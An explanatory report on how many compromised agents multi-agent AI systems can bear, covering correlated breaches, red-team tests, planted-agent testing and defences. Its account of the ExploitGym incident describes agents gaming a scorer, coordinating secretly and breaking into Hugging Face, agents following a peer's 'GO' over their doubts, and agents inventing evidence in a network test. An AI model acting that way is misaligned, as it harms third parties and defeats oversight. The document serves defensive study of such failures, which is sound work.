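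The Friedkin–Johnsen model described the discussions well. When fitted to all the rounds, it explained 85–98% of the variation in the agents' views, depending on the language model and the task. When fitted only to the rounds up to the seventh, its predictions explained 77–97% of the variation in the last three. The fit was weakest for Ministral-3-14B, the smallest language model.

To measure success, the researchers took the questions that all honest agents got right when no attacker was present. They then counted how often an honest agent began with the right answer and ended with a wrong one. In groups of six, the average rates were:

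| Attacker's position | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Hub | 65% |
| All connected | 33% |
| Leaf | 24% |

These success rates count agents that changed their answer, while the theoretical shares of 0.58, 0.31 and 0.23 measure the attacker's weight in an average of views, so the two are not equivalent even though the numbers are similar. In the model, with a peer pull of 0.5, honest agents in a fully connected group of six move only 17% of the way towards the attacker's view, which would not change a confident agent's answer.

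With two possible answers, an honest agent that starts out certain switches only if the peer pull is above a threshold. This threshold is 0.5 when the attacker is the hub, 0.83 when all agents are connected, and 0.91 for an outer agent when the attacker is another outer agent. The experiments therefore support the predicted order of the three positions but not a peer pull of 0.5. Many of the agents probably either had a higher peer pull or were unsure of their first answer.

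The choice of model mattered about as much as the attacker's position. In one set of runs with a very stubborn and persuasive attacker and moderately stubborn honest agents, the attacker's average success rate across all positions was 9% for GPT-OSS-120B and 49% for Ministral-3-14B. Mixing models may also help. In *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (2026), adding an honest agent from a different model family to a panel with one compromised member led the panel to abandon fewer correct answers.

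One agent in six is 17% of the group and one in eight is 12.5%, so neither is a small fraction. Attack success generally fell as groups grew from four to eight agents, as the model predicts, and it fell least when the attacker was the hub. None of these experiments tested a discussion among 100 agents, so the shares of 0.02 and 0.01 for groups of that size are predictions. They also assume that every agent reads every message with equal care, but in a long discussion of that size, the agent that posts most often may get far more than a hundredth of the attention.

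## Counting compromised agents when one breach reaches many

The likelihood that a system reaches its critical fraction of compromised agents depends on whether agents are compromised one at a time or together, so an operator can't estimate that likelihood from the fraction alone. In a correlated compromise, one cause, such as a shared model, supplier, update or environment, compromises many agents.

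### The same average risk in different arrangements

Suppose a system has 1,000 agents and a critical fraction of 5%, and each agent has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year. On average, ten agents will be compromised that year. If the compromises are independent, the number will rarely be far from ten, and the chance of it reaching the critical 50 is less than one in ten billion billion.

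Now suppose the agents run in 20 blocks of 50. Each block has its own server, and a breach of the server compromises all 50 agents on it. If each server has a 1% chance of a breach, each agent's risk is still 1% and the average is still ten. But a single breach now reaches the critical fraction, and the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18%

The average is ten compromised agents in every row of this table:

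| How agents fall | Chance of losing at least 5% | At least 10% | At least a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | Practically zero | Practically zero | Practically zero |
| In 100 blocks of 10 | 0.3% | Under one in 10 million | Practically zero |
| In 20 blocks of 50 | 18% | 1.7% | Under one in a billion |
| In 5 blocks of 200 | 4.9% | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| All together | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Larger blocks make breaches rarer but more damaging, so the worst arrangement depends on the critical fraction. A system that fails at 5% is worst off with blocks just large enough to reach 5%, which here means 20 blocks of 50 agents. With 25 blocks of 40, one breach compromises only 4% of the agents, and the chance of losing 5% or more drops from 18% to 2.6%. Among the arrangements in the table, a system that fails only when it loses at least a third of its agents is most at risk from a cause that all the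 agents share.

Adding agents to existing blocks does not reduce the risk. With 2,000 agents in 20 blocks of 100, the chance of losing 5% of them is still 18%.

Even a small shared risk can add more to the chance of losing many agents at once than all the independent risks combined. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has a 1% chance of being compromised in a year. 99% of that risk is independent, and the rest comes from a flaw in a model they all use. The flaw has only a 0.01% chance of causing trouble in a year, yet it makes the loss of 50 agents about a million billion times as likely as independent failures alone would.

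A shared flaw can also make votes less reliable. A group of seven agents can withstand two faulty members. If each has an independent 1% chance of being faulty, three or more are faulty in about one vote in 30,000. If all seven run on the same model and a flaw in it affects them all 1% of the time, the vote fails once in 100.

An operator can easily miss this risk because large blocks produce long quiet periods. In the system with 20 blocks, 82% of years pass without any agent being compromised, and the chance of five such years in a row is 37%. An average based on past incidents can therefore be far too low, and even a correct average does not show how many agents are compromised at once.

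### Cars from the same maker

Cars would probably be hacked in large groups too, since a flaw in one maker's software could affect all its connected cars. Vivek and colleagues found that the four largest makers in New York State (Honda, Toyota, Ford and General Motors) each accounted for about 10% of registered vehicles. They calculated that compromising one of these makers at rush hour would have a more than 40% chance of disrupting all of Manhattan. Compromising two would have a more than 95% chance of fragmenting the street network. If the cars instead used 20 separate networks, each serving 5% of them, a breach of one would have a less than 10% chance of fragmenting the city.

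These probabilities seem to assume very full roads. A lane can hold at most about 130 cars per kilometre, so one maker's 10% share would be 13 cars, which is the fragmentation threshold from the blocking calculation. But the study's other rush-hour figure, a critical fraction of 20%, implies only about 65 cars per kilometre. One maker would then have 6.5 cars per kilometre, as many as one of the 20 networks has on a full road. The risk from one maker should therefore be below 10%, and it would take two makers to raise it above 40%. The calculation also counts all of a maker's registered cars, including those that are offline.

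Even so, the danger is much greater than the average number of hacked cars would suggest. Suppose each of the four makers has a 1% chance per year of a breach that stops all its cars on full roads. At least one maker then suffers a breach in 3.9% of years. If 40% of those breaches disrupt the city, it is disrupted in about 1.6% of years. The average is 0.4% of cars. If cars were hacked independently at that rate, there would be about one stopped car for every two kilometres of lane, far below the threshold.

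### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update for Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Windows computers that received it crashed, and many could not restart until someone repaired them by hand. Microsoft estimated that the update affected about 8.5 million devices, less than 1% of all Windows devices. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, hospitals postponed treatment, and banks and broadcasters lost services.

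The update affected Windows machines that ran Falcon and were online during the roughly 78 minutes before CrowdStrike withdrew it. Falcon's customers are mostly companies and public bodies, which often install it on nearly all their computers, including those that run check-in desks and hospital records.

If a random 1% of Windows computers had crashed, an organisation with 1,000 of them would have lost about ten and probably carried on. But an organisation that used Falcon throughout could lose most of its computers within the same hour. An airline therefore needed to know what share of its own essential computers depended on one supplier's updates, and the worldwide share was almost irrelevant to it.

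No attacker was involved. A supplier that can change many machines at once can also break them by accident, so an estimate that counts only break-ins leaves out part of the risk.

### Counting causes

When one breach can compromise many agents, the operator can list the models, tools and suppliers that agents share and count how many agents depend on each. Suppose that, of 1,000 agents, 600 run on one model and 400 on another, 250 use the same add-on tool, and 30 take instructions from the same outside supplier. If the critical fraction is 10%, or 100 agents, a failure of either model or of the tool is enough to bring down the system. A failure of the supplier would affect only 30 agents, so it could bring down the system only in combination with another failure.

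If each model has a 0.5% chance per year of a failure that compromises all its agents, and the tool has a 2% chance, the system's yearly risk from these causes is about 3%. These chances are hard to estimate, especially for new models, but it is usually easy to count the agents each cause can reach. A cause may also compromise only some of those agents. If the faulty tool compromises a third of the agents that use it, the total is about 83, which is below the critical fraction.

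### An attack by 700 agents

In July 2026 OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of how well AI models can exploit flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 communicated through an improvised message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed the events from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

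One agent started the main board on the evening of 8 July. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same store of software packages, and left a request for help there. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

Many of the agents had impossible tasks and were trying to trick the automatic scorer into passing them. They were looking for information about the scorer at Hugging Face. On 10 July one agent found working login details for the site, and early the next morning it found a way to extract data from the company's servers. Another agent confirmed the method on the board. Participation in the attack then rose within hours from about 20% to more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board.

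OpenAI withheld the exact number of agents it had started. If there were at least 20,000, the 700 attackers were at most 3.5% of the population, and the agent that started the board was at most 0.005%.

### What the other agents contributed

Agents got information, methods and instructions from the board. One agent became a coordinator and sent about 10% of all assignments while it was active. Nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Some agents gave up the chance to complete their own task to run experiments for the group.

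Other agents' messages could also override an agent's doubts. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Such messages could restrain agents too. When one agent asked the group whether it could email a dataset's owner, another vetoed the idea and the first dropped it.

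A few agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, but none that did.

For 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the investigators had an AI model classify the reasons the agents gave in their written reasoning. An agent could have several:

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
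|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. The classifications suggest that most agents joined because they expected the attack to help with the test, while a sizeable minority also responded to the group. The last two figures could understate the role of other agents, because an agent's written reasoning may not mention everything that influenced it.

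### Did the agents share a cause or influence one another?

Anderson argues that copies of a model tend to fail together, because something in a situation that leads one copy to misbehave is likely to affect other copies in the same situation. A large group can then suddenly start misbehaving, even if no member had a lasting harmful goal beforehand. Tests that look only for such goals would not reveal the danger.

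Much of the evidence fits this argument. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on the same internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model. The agents also faced the same kind of obstacle. According to OpenAI, none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Each of them was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to be discussed as one of the other 700.

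Different agents also kept inventing the same things. Some had started another board about five hours before the main one, whose founder did not know about it. Two agents independently thought of personal mailboxes. OpenAI's technical report traces the habit of leaving notes to training in May, when an agent left a message asking others for a file it lacked. OpenAI cleared that earlier board in early July without recognising its importance. After the tests restarted on 7 July, agents were communicating again within a day. The research model had been in training while the first board existed, which may explain why its copies returned to the idea so quickly.

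These facts also support an objection to treating the incident as contagion. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. The board may therefore have brought together agents already inclined to misbehave, instead of corrupting well-behaved ones. In support of this, Wijk and colleagues report that the agents that found the board had usually received an impossible task and were searching the package store for a way around it.

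A common cause explains why so many agents wanted to cheat, but not why hundreds of them turned to the same company on the same morning. That happened after one agent shared a method that worked. Without the board, most of the others would have had neither the method nor the login details, and some would not have been told to join. The agents' willingness to cheat probably came mainly from their shared training and tasks, while the choice of target and the speed of the attack came from communication. OpenAI's analysis includes both, listing cheating, persistence on impossible tasks, unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another as contributing patterns.

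This makes the incident different from the measured outbreaks, in which an initially uncompromised agent adopts a goal from a compromised one. One message on the board could also reach hundreds of agents at once, so dividing 700 attackers by one founder does not give a reproduction number. The incident also does not show that the critical fraction was 0.005%, because other agents were already communicating elsewhere and someone else would probably have started a similar board if the founder had not.

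### What the investigation leaves open

The transcripts do not show how much the board changed the agents' behaviour, because OpenAI supplied them and selected most of them by searching for agents that had used the board. A proper comparison would need agents with the same model and tasks but no way to communicate. The investigation also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. One researcher told the investigators that training agents to collaborate might explain why they followed one another's instructions, but nobody has published a test of this.

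It is also unclear how far the attack would have gone. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the attack's most important coordinators, stopped running at the same time. The investigators suspect an outside process ended them, but do not know what it was. Activity had already fallen sharply by the time Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July.

The investigation may also have suffered from a correlated failure. The investigators could not read all the transcripts, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to analyse them. They found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was analysing, and in one case did not make clear that an action was malicious and deceptive. They did not catch it lying, but could not rule that out.

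A setting shared by many agents can greatly affect how many of them misbehave. During the incident, the agents ran without the standing instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its public products. When OpenAI added these in a later ExploitGym test, the tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some cases. If one agent in 2,000 misbehaves with such protection, a population of 1,000 will usually contain no misbehaving agents. If a faulty update removes the protection from all of them and raises the rate a hundredfold, about 50 will misbehave.

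## Testing a deployment by planting compromised agents

An operator seldom knows the inputs to the formulas for a critical fraction, such as how much agents yield to their peers or how often they pass on a compromise. The operator can instead measure the fraction directly by planting compromised agents in a copy of the system and adding more until the copy fails.

### Before planting anything

The operator first decides how to measure failure, for example "more than a tenth of orders go out wrong within 24 hours". The measure should count bad results, because many failures produce no error message. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 29,000 runs of small teams of agents, mostly with one message lost, late or altered. About 21% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble. The figure was 76% when a message arrived with part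 of its content missing.

The next step is to record how often the healthy system fails. *TAMAS* (Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues, 2025), a standard set of attacks on teams of four agents, also includes 100 harmless tasks, 20 for each of five teams. Running GPT-4o, the teams completed 79% of these tasks when a central coordinator assigned the work, but only 49% when the agents took turns in a fixed order. If failure means an unfinished task, the turn-taking teams fail 51% of the time with no compromised agents, so their critical fraction is zero. Zhou and colleagues accounted for such failures by pairing each disrupted run with a clean run of the same task. One of their measures counts only the tasks the clean run completed.

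The operator then maps which agents interact with each other, using records of their messages and of every file, tool and memory they share. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that records messages between agents and can disturb a chosen link, for instance by delaying its messages.

### Planting and searching

The copy must have no route to real services, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face did so during a test. Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, recommends testing in stages that gradually increase exposure to possible harm.

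An operator can make an agent misbehave by changing its instructions, or leave the agent alone and alter the messages it sends. Huang, Zhou and colleagues tried both in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024). With GPT-3.5, altered messages did slightly more damage, lowering scores by 12.1 points out of 100 compared with 11.4 for changed instructions. With GPT-4o, changed instructions did far more damage (18.2 points against 11.3). The models differed partly because GPT-3.5 tended to forget that it had been told to make mistakes, so an operator should check that each planted agent really misbehaves. Zhou and colleagues left out 318 of 16,200 planned disruptions because the run ended before the fault could take effect.

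The number and position of compromised agents need to vary separately, because if both change at once, nobody can tell which caused the failure. The operator can compromise the same number of agents among the hubs, at random, and among the least connected agents, then repeat each placement with other numbers.

It is best to begin with a few widely spaced fractions, such as 1%, 5%, 20% and 50%, because failures do not always rise with the number of faults. In some of Huang and colleagues' tests, planted errors improved the results because an obvious mistake made other agents recheck the work and correct older mistakes too. Once the failure rate crosses 50% between two of the fractions, the operator tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the crossing, and repeats. Passaro and colleagues searched this way, with 200 runs at each fraction. Narrowing the gap between 5% and 20% to less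 than one percentage point takes four more steps.

That makes eight fractions and 1,600 runs for each placement. If each agent costs 10 cents per run, testing one placement costs $16,000 for a system of 100 agents and $160,000 for a system of 1,000.

### How many runs

If a system truly fails in a share r of runs, the 95% margin on the rate measured in n independent runs is about

1.96 × √(r(1 − r)/n)

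If r is 50% over 200 runs, the margin is 6.9 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 57%. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs.

| Runs | 95% margin at a true rate of 50% | Chance that a true rate of 45% looks like 50% or more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 31 points | 50% |
| 50 | 14 points | 28% |
| 200 | 7 points | 9% |
| 800 | 3.5 points | 0.3% |

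The last column matters because one misleading result sends the search into the wrong half, and it never returns to the correct one. New runs on either side of the final answer will usually expose such an error.

The margin matters less when the failure rate rises steeply with the compromised share. If the failure rate rises from 30% to 70% as the compromised share goes from 8% to 12%, a 7-point margin in the failure rate corresponds to only 0.7 points of compromised share. If the same rise happens between compromised shares of 5% and 25%, the margin corresponds to 3.5 points.

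The formula also assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the 200 runs consist of ten tasks repeated 20 times each, and results on the same task have a correlation of 0.5. They are then worth about 19 independent runs, and the margin grows to 22 points. For the same number of runs, using more tasks with fewer repetitions gives a smaller margin. Zhou and colleagues used 100 tasks with three repetitions and calculated their margins by task.

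An operator who can accept only a 1% chance of failure needs a different test. They must complete 299 runs without a failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1%.

### Why small groups mislead

Testing six agents is much cheaper than testing 1,000, but it cannot find a threshold of 3%, because a single compromised agent is already 17% of the group.

The threshold at a reproduction number of one is also less sharp in a small group. In *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) simulated a false claim spreading among 32 agents, with 500 runs per setting, and counted an outbreak once seven agents had repeated the claim. The share of runs with an outbreak rose from 5% at a reproduction number of 0.64 to 20% at 1.2 and 58% at 2.4, with no jump at one. Seven agents are 22% of this group but only 0.7% of a population of 1,000,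 where the operator might not notice such a short chain.

Niu and colleagues also tested six live agents running Grok 4.3. The agent that started with the false claim convinced a third of the agents it was linked to, whether it had two, four or five links. With five links, it reached the whole group in one step, so there were no new agents left to show whether the claim would keep spreading.

A small test can make a large deployment look more or less fragile than it is. *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* counts larger system size as a protection in discussions, so a test with six agents may overstate the risk to a large discussion. In the naming games, the threshold could rise or fall with group size. The operator can repeat the test with, say, 50, 100 and 200 agents. If the share of compromised agents needed to destabilise the system stays the same, it is more likely to hold for 1,000. If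 the number needed stays the same, as it would where compromising a single coordinator is enough, the threshold should be given as a number of agents rather than a percentage.

### A live network of more than 100 agents

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, could post, trade and send private messages. The agents ran on several OpenAI models and had weeks of history.

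In one test, the researchers sent a single malicious message to one agent. The message reached all six agents in the test group, and each disclosed private data and passed the message on. It then returned to the first agent and kept circulating for more than 12 minutes, until the agents hit limits on how many actions they could take. This used over 100 model calls, which the agents' owners paid for.

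In another test, the researchers got one agent to post a false accusation against another and nudged a few others to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, some of which invented evidence. The accusing agent wrote 108 of the comments.

A few agents became cautious without specific instructions. One posted frequent warnings. Another wrote a statement on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Microsoft Research does not report how far the attacks' success rate fell, and the test had no comparison group without the statement.

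These tests show what can spread, but they do not give a critical fraction. One agent is less than 1% of the platform, but the message circulated only within a group of six, and the researchers did not vary the number of compromised agents. When the same population is tested repeatedly, agents may also have learned caution from earlier runs, so each run should start from the same saved state.

### Chains, hierarchies and flat teams

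Huang and colleagues made one agent faulty in each of six systems with two to five agents. Zhou and colleagues compared teams with the same three labels two years later, and the order changed:

| Test | Chain | Hierarchy | Flat team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues: average points lost | 23.7 | 5.5 | 10.5 |
| Zhou and colleagues: tasks completed despite a fault | 3.3% | 3.2% | 53.0% |

The same labels refer to different designs in the two studies. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, the top agent saw several answers to the same task. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, the supervisor received its evidence from a single worker, while the flat team had an extra link that carried the same evidence directly to the agent making the decision. In both studies, the team whose final agent had a second source did best.

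The flat team's extra link helped mostly when a fault affected the handover of finished evidence. When the fault affected an earlier request, the three designs differed by less than one percentage point. The link would not help against a compromised worker, because the worker could send the same false evidence by both routes.

The effect of an attack also depends on the task. In the flat team, altering the content of a message caused 99.6% of online shopping tasks to fail but only 3.1% of software repairs. Removing part of the content caused 53% of the shopping tasks and all of the repairs to fail. An operator therefore needs to test with the tasks the deployment performs.

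### Four agents under attack

*TAMAS* tests ten models on 300 attack cases in five fields, including finance and healthcare. When one agent in four behaved erratically, attacks succeeded in 20–70% of cases across three team structures. When agents colluded, the success rate was 16% or less in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and team structure.

Kavathekar and colleagues explain that in several cases one colluding agent completed its part and the other did not, which did not count as a successful attack. The results therefore do not show that colluding agents are safer, since the score depends on what counts as failure as well as on the attack. Each rate comes from 50 cases, which gives a margin of error of up to 14 percentage points, and a team of four can only test fractions in steps of 25%.

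### How a test can mislead

**Testing with a fixed list of attacks** can make a system look safer than it is. NIST, the American standards institute, found that an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet resisted hijacking attempts that had worked on the previous version, but attacks developed for the new version succeeded much more often. Testers can detect this problem by giving skilled people a few days to adapt their attacks and checking whether failures jump. NIST and its partners also analysed a public competition in which people tried to hijack 13 leading models, which is closer to a real attack than a fixed list is.

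Some **models recognise a test**. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple detector reading a model's internal activity could tell test prompts from ordinary ones better than chance in all six models studied. A model that recognises a test may not act on it. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites a study in which only five of 25 models showed a gap in compliance of more than 1%. To check whether agents behave differently in the copy, the operator can give it and the live system the same harmless tasks and compare how often agents refuse, verify or report something. If the copy's agents are more careful, the critical fraction measured there is probably too high for the live system.

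A test that **stops too early** counts slow failures as successes. Niu and colleagues found that at most 1% of their simulations in any setting still had an active claim at the end, so running them longer could have raised the outbreak rate by at most one percentage point. Tests on sparse networks may need to run longer. In one of Passaro and colleagues' word games, agents with four partners each took 12 times as long to agree as agents who could meet anyone.

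**Missing routes** are harder to notice. The ExploitGym agents that Wijk and colleagues investigated communicated through a package store. A map of permitted messages would have left out the store and shown no links between the agents. To test for missing routes, the operator can block every link on the map and then plant a compromised agent. If the other agents' behaviour still differs from the healthy baseline, the influence probably travelled by a route that isn't on the map.

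Finally, **a new model version** can change the result. After each update, the operator can repeat 200 runs at the old critical fraction. If the failure rate has moved by more than about 10 percentage points, the change is probably not due to chance, and the operator has to search for the critical fraction again. This margin is wider than the 7 points for a single measurement because both the old and new rates are uncertain.

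### What to report

A percentage is of little use to anyone else without its denominator, the placement of the compromised agents, the number of runs, the model versions and the time horizon. For an invented system that handles orders, a good report might read:

"We tested an isolated copy of the deployment with 400 agents, all running the 1 December model version. With 28 compromised agents (7%) placed at random, more than a tenth of orders went wrong within 24 hours in 104 of 200 runs (52%, with a 95% range of 45–59%). With no compromised agents, this happened in 4 of 200 runs. Nine compromised agents (about 2%) had the same effect when placed in the most connected positions. The attackers followed a fixed script. In 3% of runs, the error rate was still rising at the deadline."

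## Raising the fraction a system can bear, and what it costs

An operator whose test shows a critical fraction of 2% may need to raise it to 10%. Most ways of raising it change one of the quantities that determine it, such as spare capacity or the reproduction number, and every way costs money, slows the system or reduces cooperation.

### Separate networks

Splitting agents into unconnected compartments limits how many a single breach can reach. Vivek and colleagues proposed dividing cars among 20 separate networks. A breach of one would have a less than 10% chance of fragmenting Manhattan's streets, so an attacker would have to break into several at once. If every car were connected to one of these networks, an attacker would have to breach two of them on completely full roads, or six in midday traffic, to stop 13 cars per kilometre of lane.

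Twenty compartments also give an attacker 20 places to break in, so each has to hold well under the critical fraction of agents. Suppose a system fails when it loses 10% of its agents, and each compartment has a 1% chance of a breach per year. An undivided system fails in 1% of years. Ten equal compartments raise that to 9.6%, because one breach is still enough to cause failure. With 20 compartments, the system survives one breach and fails in 1.7% of years, and with 25 it survives two and fails in 0.2%.

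Each network needs its own servers, login details and updates, and cars on different networks cannot warn one another directly about ice or an accident. If all 20 networks run the same software, a flaw in it can let an attacker into all of them despite the separation.

### Spare capacity and limits on requests

If agents share their work equally, a system needs spare capacity of f/(1 − f) to survive losing a fraction f of them. That is 11% for a tenth of the agents, 33% for a quarter and 100% for half. Idle capacity costs money. In the model of the New England grid, withstanding a 9% rise in demand added about 6% to operating costs.

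Limiting requests to a shared tool is much cheaper than adding capacity. With 20% spare capacity and 50 requests a minute from each compromised agent, the critical fraction was about 0.4%. Raising it to 10% with capacity alone would mean building the tool for nearly six times its normal load. Capping every agent at three requests a minute would also raise it to 10%, without any added capacity, but an honest agent with a sudden burst of work would have to wait.

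Limiting retries does little harm during an overload, because retries cannot add capacity. In the earlier example of an overloaded tool, allowing one retry per request instead of three cuts the load from about 2,130 attempts a minute to about 1,480. In both cases 3.6% of requests never succeed, the same as with no retries. However, retries do help with brief random faults. If each attempt has a 10% chance of failing, one retry leaves 1% of requests unserved and three leave 0.01%.

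A cap on messages might also help against committed minorities. In the word games of Passaro and colleagues, a much smaller minority was enough when it occupied the hubs, because hubs take part in more conversations. If all agents had the same number of conversations, no position would offer that advantage. Nobody has tested such a cap as a defence, and it would slow down agents that coordinate many others.

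In a chain of agents that react to one another, longer gaps serve the same purpose as spare capacity. In the cruise-control example, lengthening the gap between cars from 1.5 to 2 seconds raised the critical fraction from zero to about 5%. The longer gap also cuts the number of cars a lane can carry by about a fifth, at 50 km/h and with cars five metres long.

### Immunising agents

An immune agent neither adopts a compromise nor passes it on. Suppose each compromised agent would convert R others in a population with no immunity. If a random share v of the agents is immune, that share of the attempts fails, and the reproduction number drops to R(1 − v). This is below one when

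v > 1 − 1/R

A third of the agents have to be immune when R is 1.5, half when R is 2, and 75% when R is 4. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani, in *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, show that the same formula, 1 − 1/R, gives the share that stays compromised if no agents are immune, provided agents have similar numbers of links and can be compromised again after cleanup.

Real protection is imperfect. If it works on a share e of the agents that receive it, the operator has to protect (1 − 1/R)/e of the population. When R is 4 and e is 90%, that is 83%. With the same R, even protecting every agent is not enough if e is below 75%.

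Protecting hubs first means protecting far fewer agents, because a hub is both more likely to be compromised and able to pass the compromise to more agents. The earlier network has 50 hubs with 42 links each and 950 agents with two. If a compromise crosses about 18% of links, each newly compromised agent compromises four others on average early in the outbreak.

| Agents to immunise | Number needed out of 1,000 |
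|---|---|
| Random agents | 750 |
| Random neighbours of random agents | About 105 |
| The agents with the most links | 39 |

The middle row uses a method from Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham's *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations*. The operator picks agents at random, asks each to name one agent it deals with, and protects the named agent. Only 5% of the agents in this example are hubs, but more than half of all links lead to a hub, so the named agents include most of the hubs. In networks with a few enormous hubs, random immunisation has to cover nearly the whole network, while this method has to cover about 25% of it.

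Targeting the hubs directly requires a map of the whole network. The review *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014) notes that this knowledge makes targeting effective but is rarely complete in practice. An operator with message logs can map its network better than a health service can, but the map can still miss a hub, such as the package store in the ExploitGym incident. Targeting also helps less where agents have similar numbers of links. In a plain random network with an R of 4, it lowers the share of agents that need protection from 75% to 36%.

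### Safety instructions and false memories

In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues (2025) measured how protecting language-model agents affects their cooperation. They simulated a chemistry laboratory run by seven agents and sent one of them a malicious instruction meant to cause an explosion. They tried two defences: adding safety instructions, and planting a false memory of safely handling a different malicious request, which they call a vaccine. The passive version of each defence only taught the agent to be wary or refuse, while the active version also taught it to warn the others.

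The team then asked agents to carry out odd but harmless requests, to see whether the defences had made them less helpful. The averages over five OpenAI models were:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion | Harmless requests accepted |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 87% |
| Passive instructions | 87% | 52% |
| Active instructions | 88% | 61% |
| Passive vaccine | 83% | 88% |
| Active vaccine | 90% | 88% |

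The active vaccine made the group safer with no measurable loss of cooperation. With 180 runs per row, its gain over no defence is too large to be chance, but its lead over the instructions could be chance.

The averages combine models that responded very differently. With the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, both kinds of instructions prevented every explosion, but acceptance of harmless requests fell from 92% to 26% or less. With GPT-3.5, instructions made explosions more frequent. GPT-4o mini failed in half its runs with or without the passive vaccine. An operator therefore has to test a defence on the model it will protect.

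Active vaccines cut the explosion rate from 23% to 10%, a factor of 2.3. The experiment did not measure their effect on the reproduction number, R. If they cut R by the same factor, vaccines alone could stop a compromise only when R started below 2.3. The attacks were also simple, and nobody adapted them to the defences. Accepting odd requests is only a rough measure of how well agents work together.

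### A cure that spreads

An operator who cannot protect every agent may be able to release a cure that spreads from agent to agent. In *Cowpox*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) simulated 128 agents that chatted in pairs about images from their own albums while a malicious image spread among them. Four agents could recognise harmful output and produce a harmless image that other agents preferred to the malicious one.

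By round 50, these four agents (3% of the population) had reduced the share of agents misbehaving from 94–99% to 0–3%. But 84–92% of all agents had already misbehaved at least once by round 32. The cure therefore helps a system recover but does little to prevent misbehaviour, so it would come too late if one harmful action per agent is enough to do the damage. With 16 defenders instead of four, the peak was much lower, at about 40%.

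The cure made conversations monotonous, because the agents kept choosing the same one or two images, and it could not fully restore lost information. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, argue that a shared cure inevitably makes agents more alike. In their alternative, each agent simulates future conversations using several personalities. If the answers are suspiciously similar, the agent searches its own album for the cause and deletes it. This kept the share of agents ever infected below 5.5%, compared with over 95% without a defence, but the simulations require extra computing.

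### More agents, stubborner agents and trust scores

*Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors* discusses three ways to weaken a persuasive attacker: adding honest agents, making honest agents more stubborn, and reducing the weight they give the attacker.

Adding agents reduces the attacker's share of the outcome, which fell in the earlier example from 0.31 in a fully connected group of six to 0.02 in a group of 100. But if every agent reads every other agent's messages, the number of messages to read in each round rises from 30 to 9,900.

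Stubbornness is easy to add, since an operator can ask for it in the agents' instructions. In the model, lowering the peer pull from 0.9 to 0.5 raised the critical fraction from 9% to 33%. In the experiments, more stubborn and more persuasive honest agents generally resisted better, though the smallest model, Ministral-3-14B, improved only modestly. But a stubborn agent also resists good arguments. If its peer pull is below 0.5 and it starts out certain of a wrong answer, it will keep that answer even when all its peers are certain of the right one, so a group of such agents may never agree, even though it is hard to capture.

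Trust scores are meant to avoid this by making agents sceptical only of unreliable peers. The system's owner checks each agent's first answer to questions with known answers, then attaches a score to its messages. Agents are instructed to give high scores more weight than a simple majority. In the warm-up version, the owner sets the scores using ten questions and then keeps them fixed. In the updating version, all agents start with equal scores, and the owner revises them on a random fifth of the questions. The researchers also combined the two versions.

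The table gives the share of correct answers that the attacker overturned. The last two columns are for an attacker that answers honestly during the warm-up and lies afterwards.

| Model | No scores | Updates | Warm-up | Warm-up, patient attacker | Warm-up and updates, patient attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 35% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 5% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
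| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
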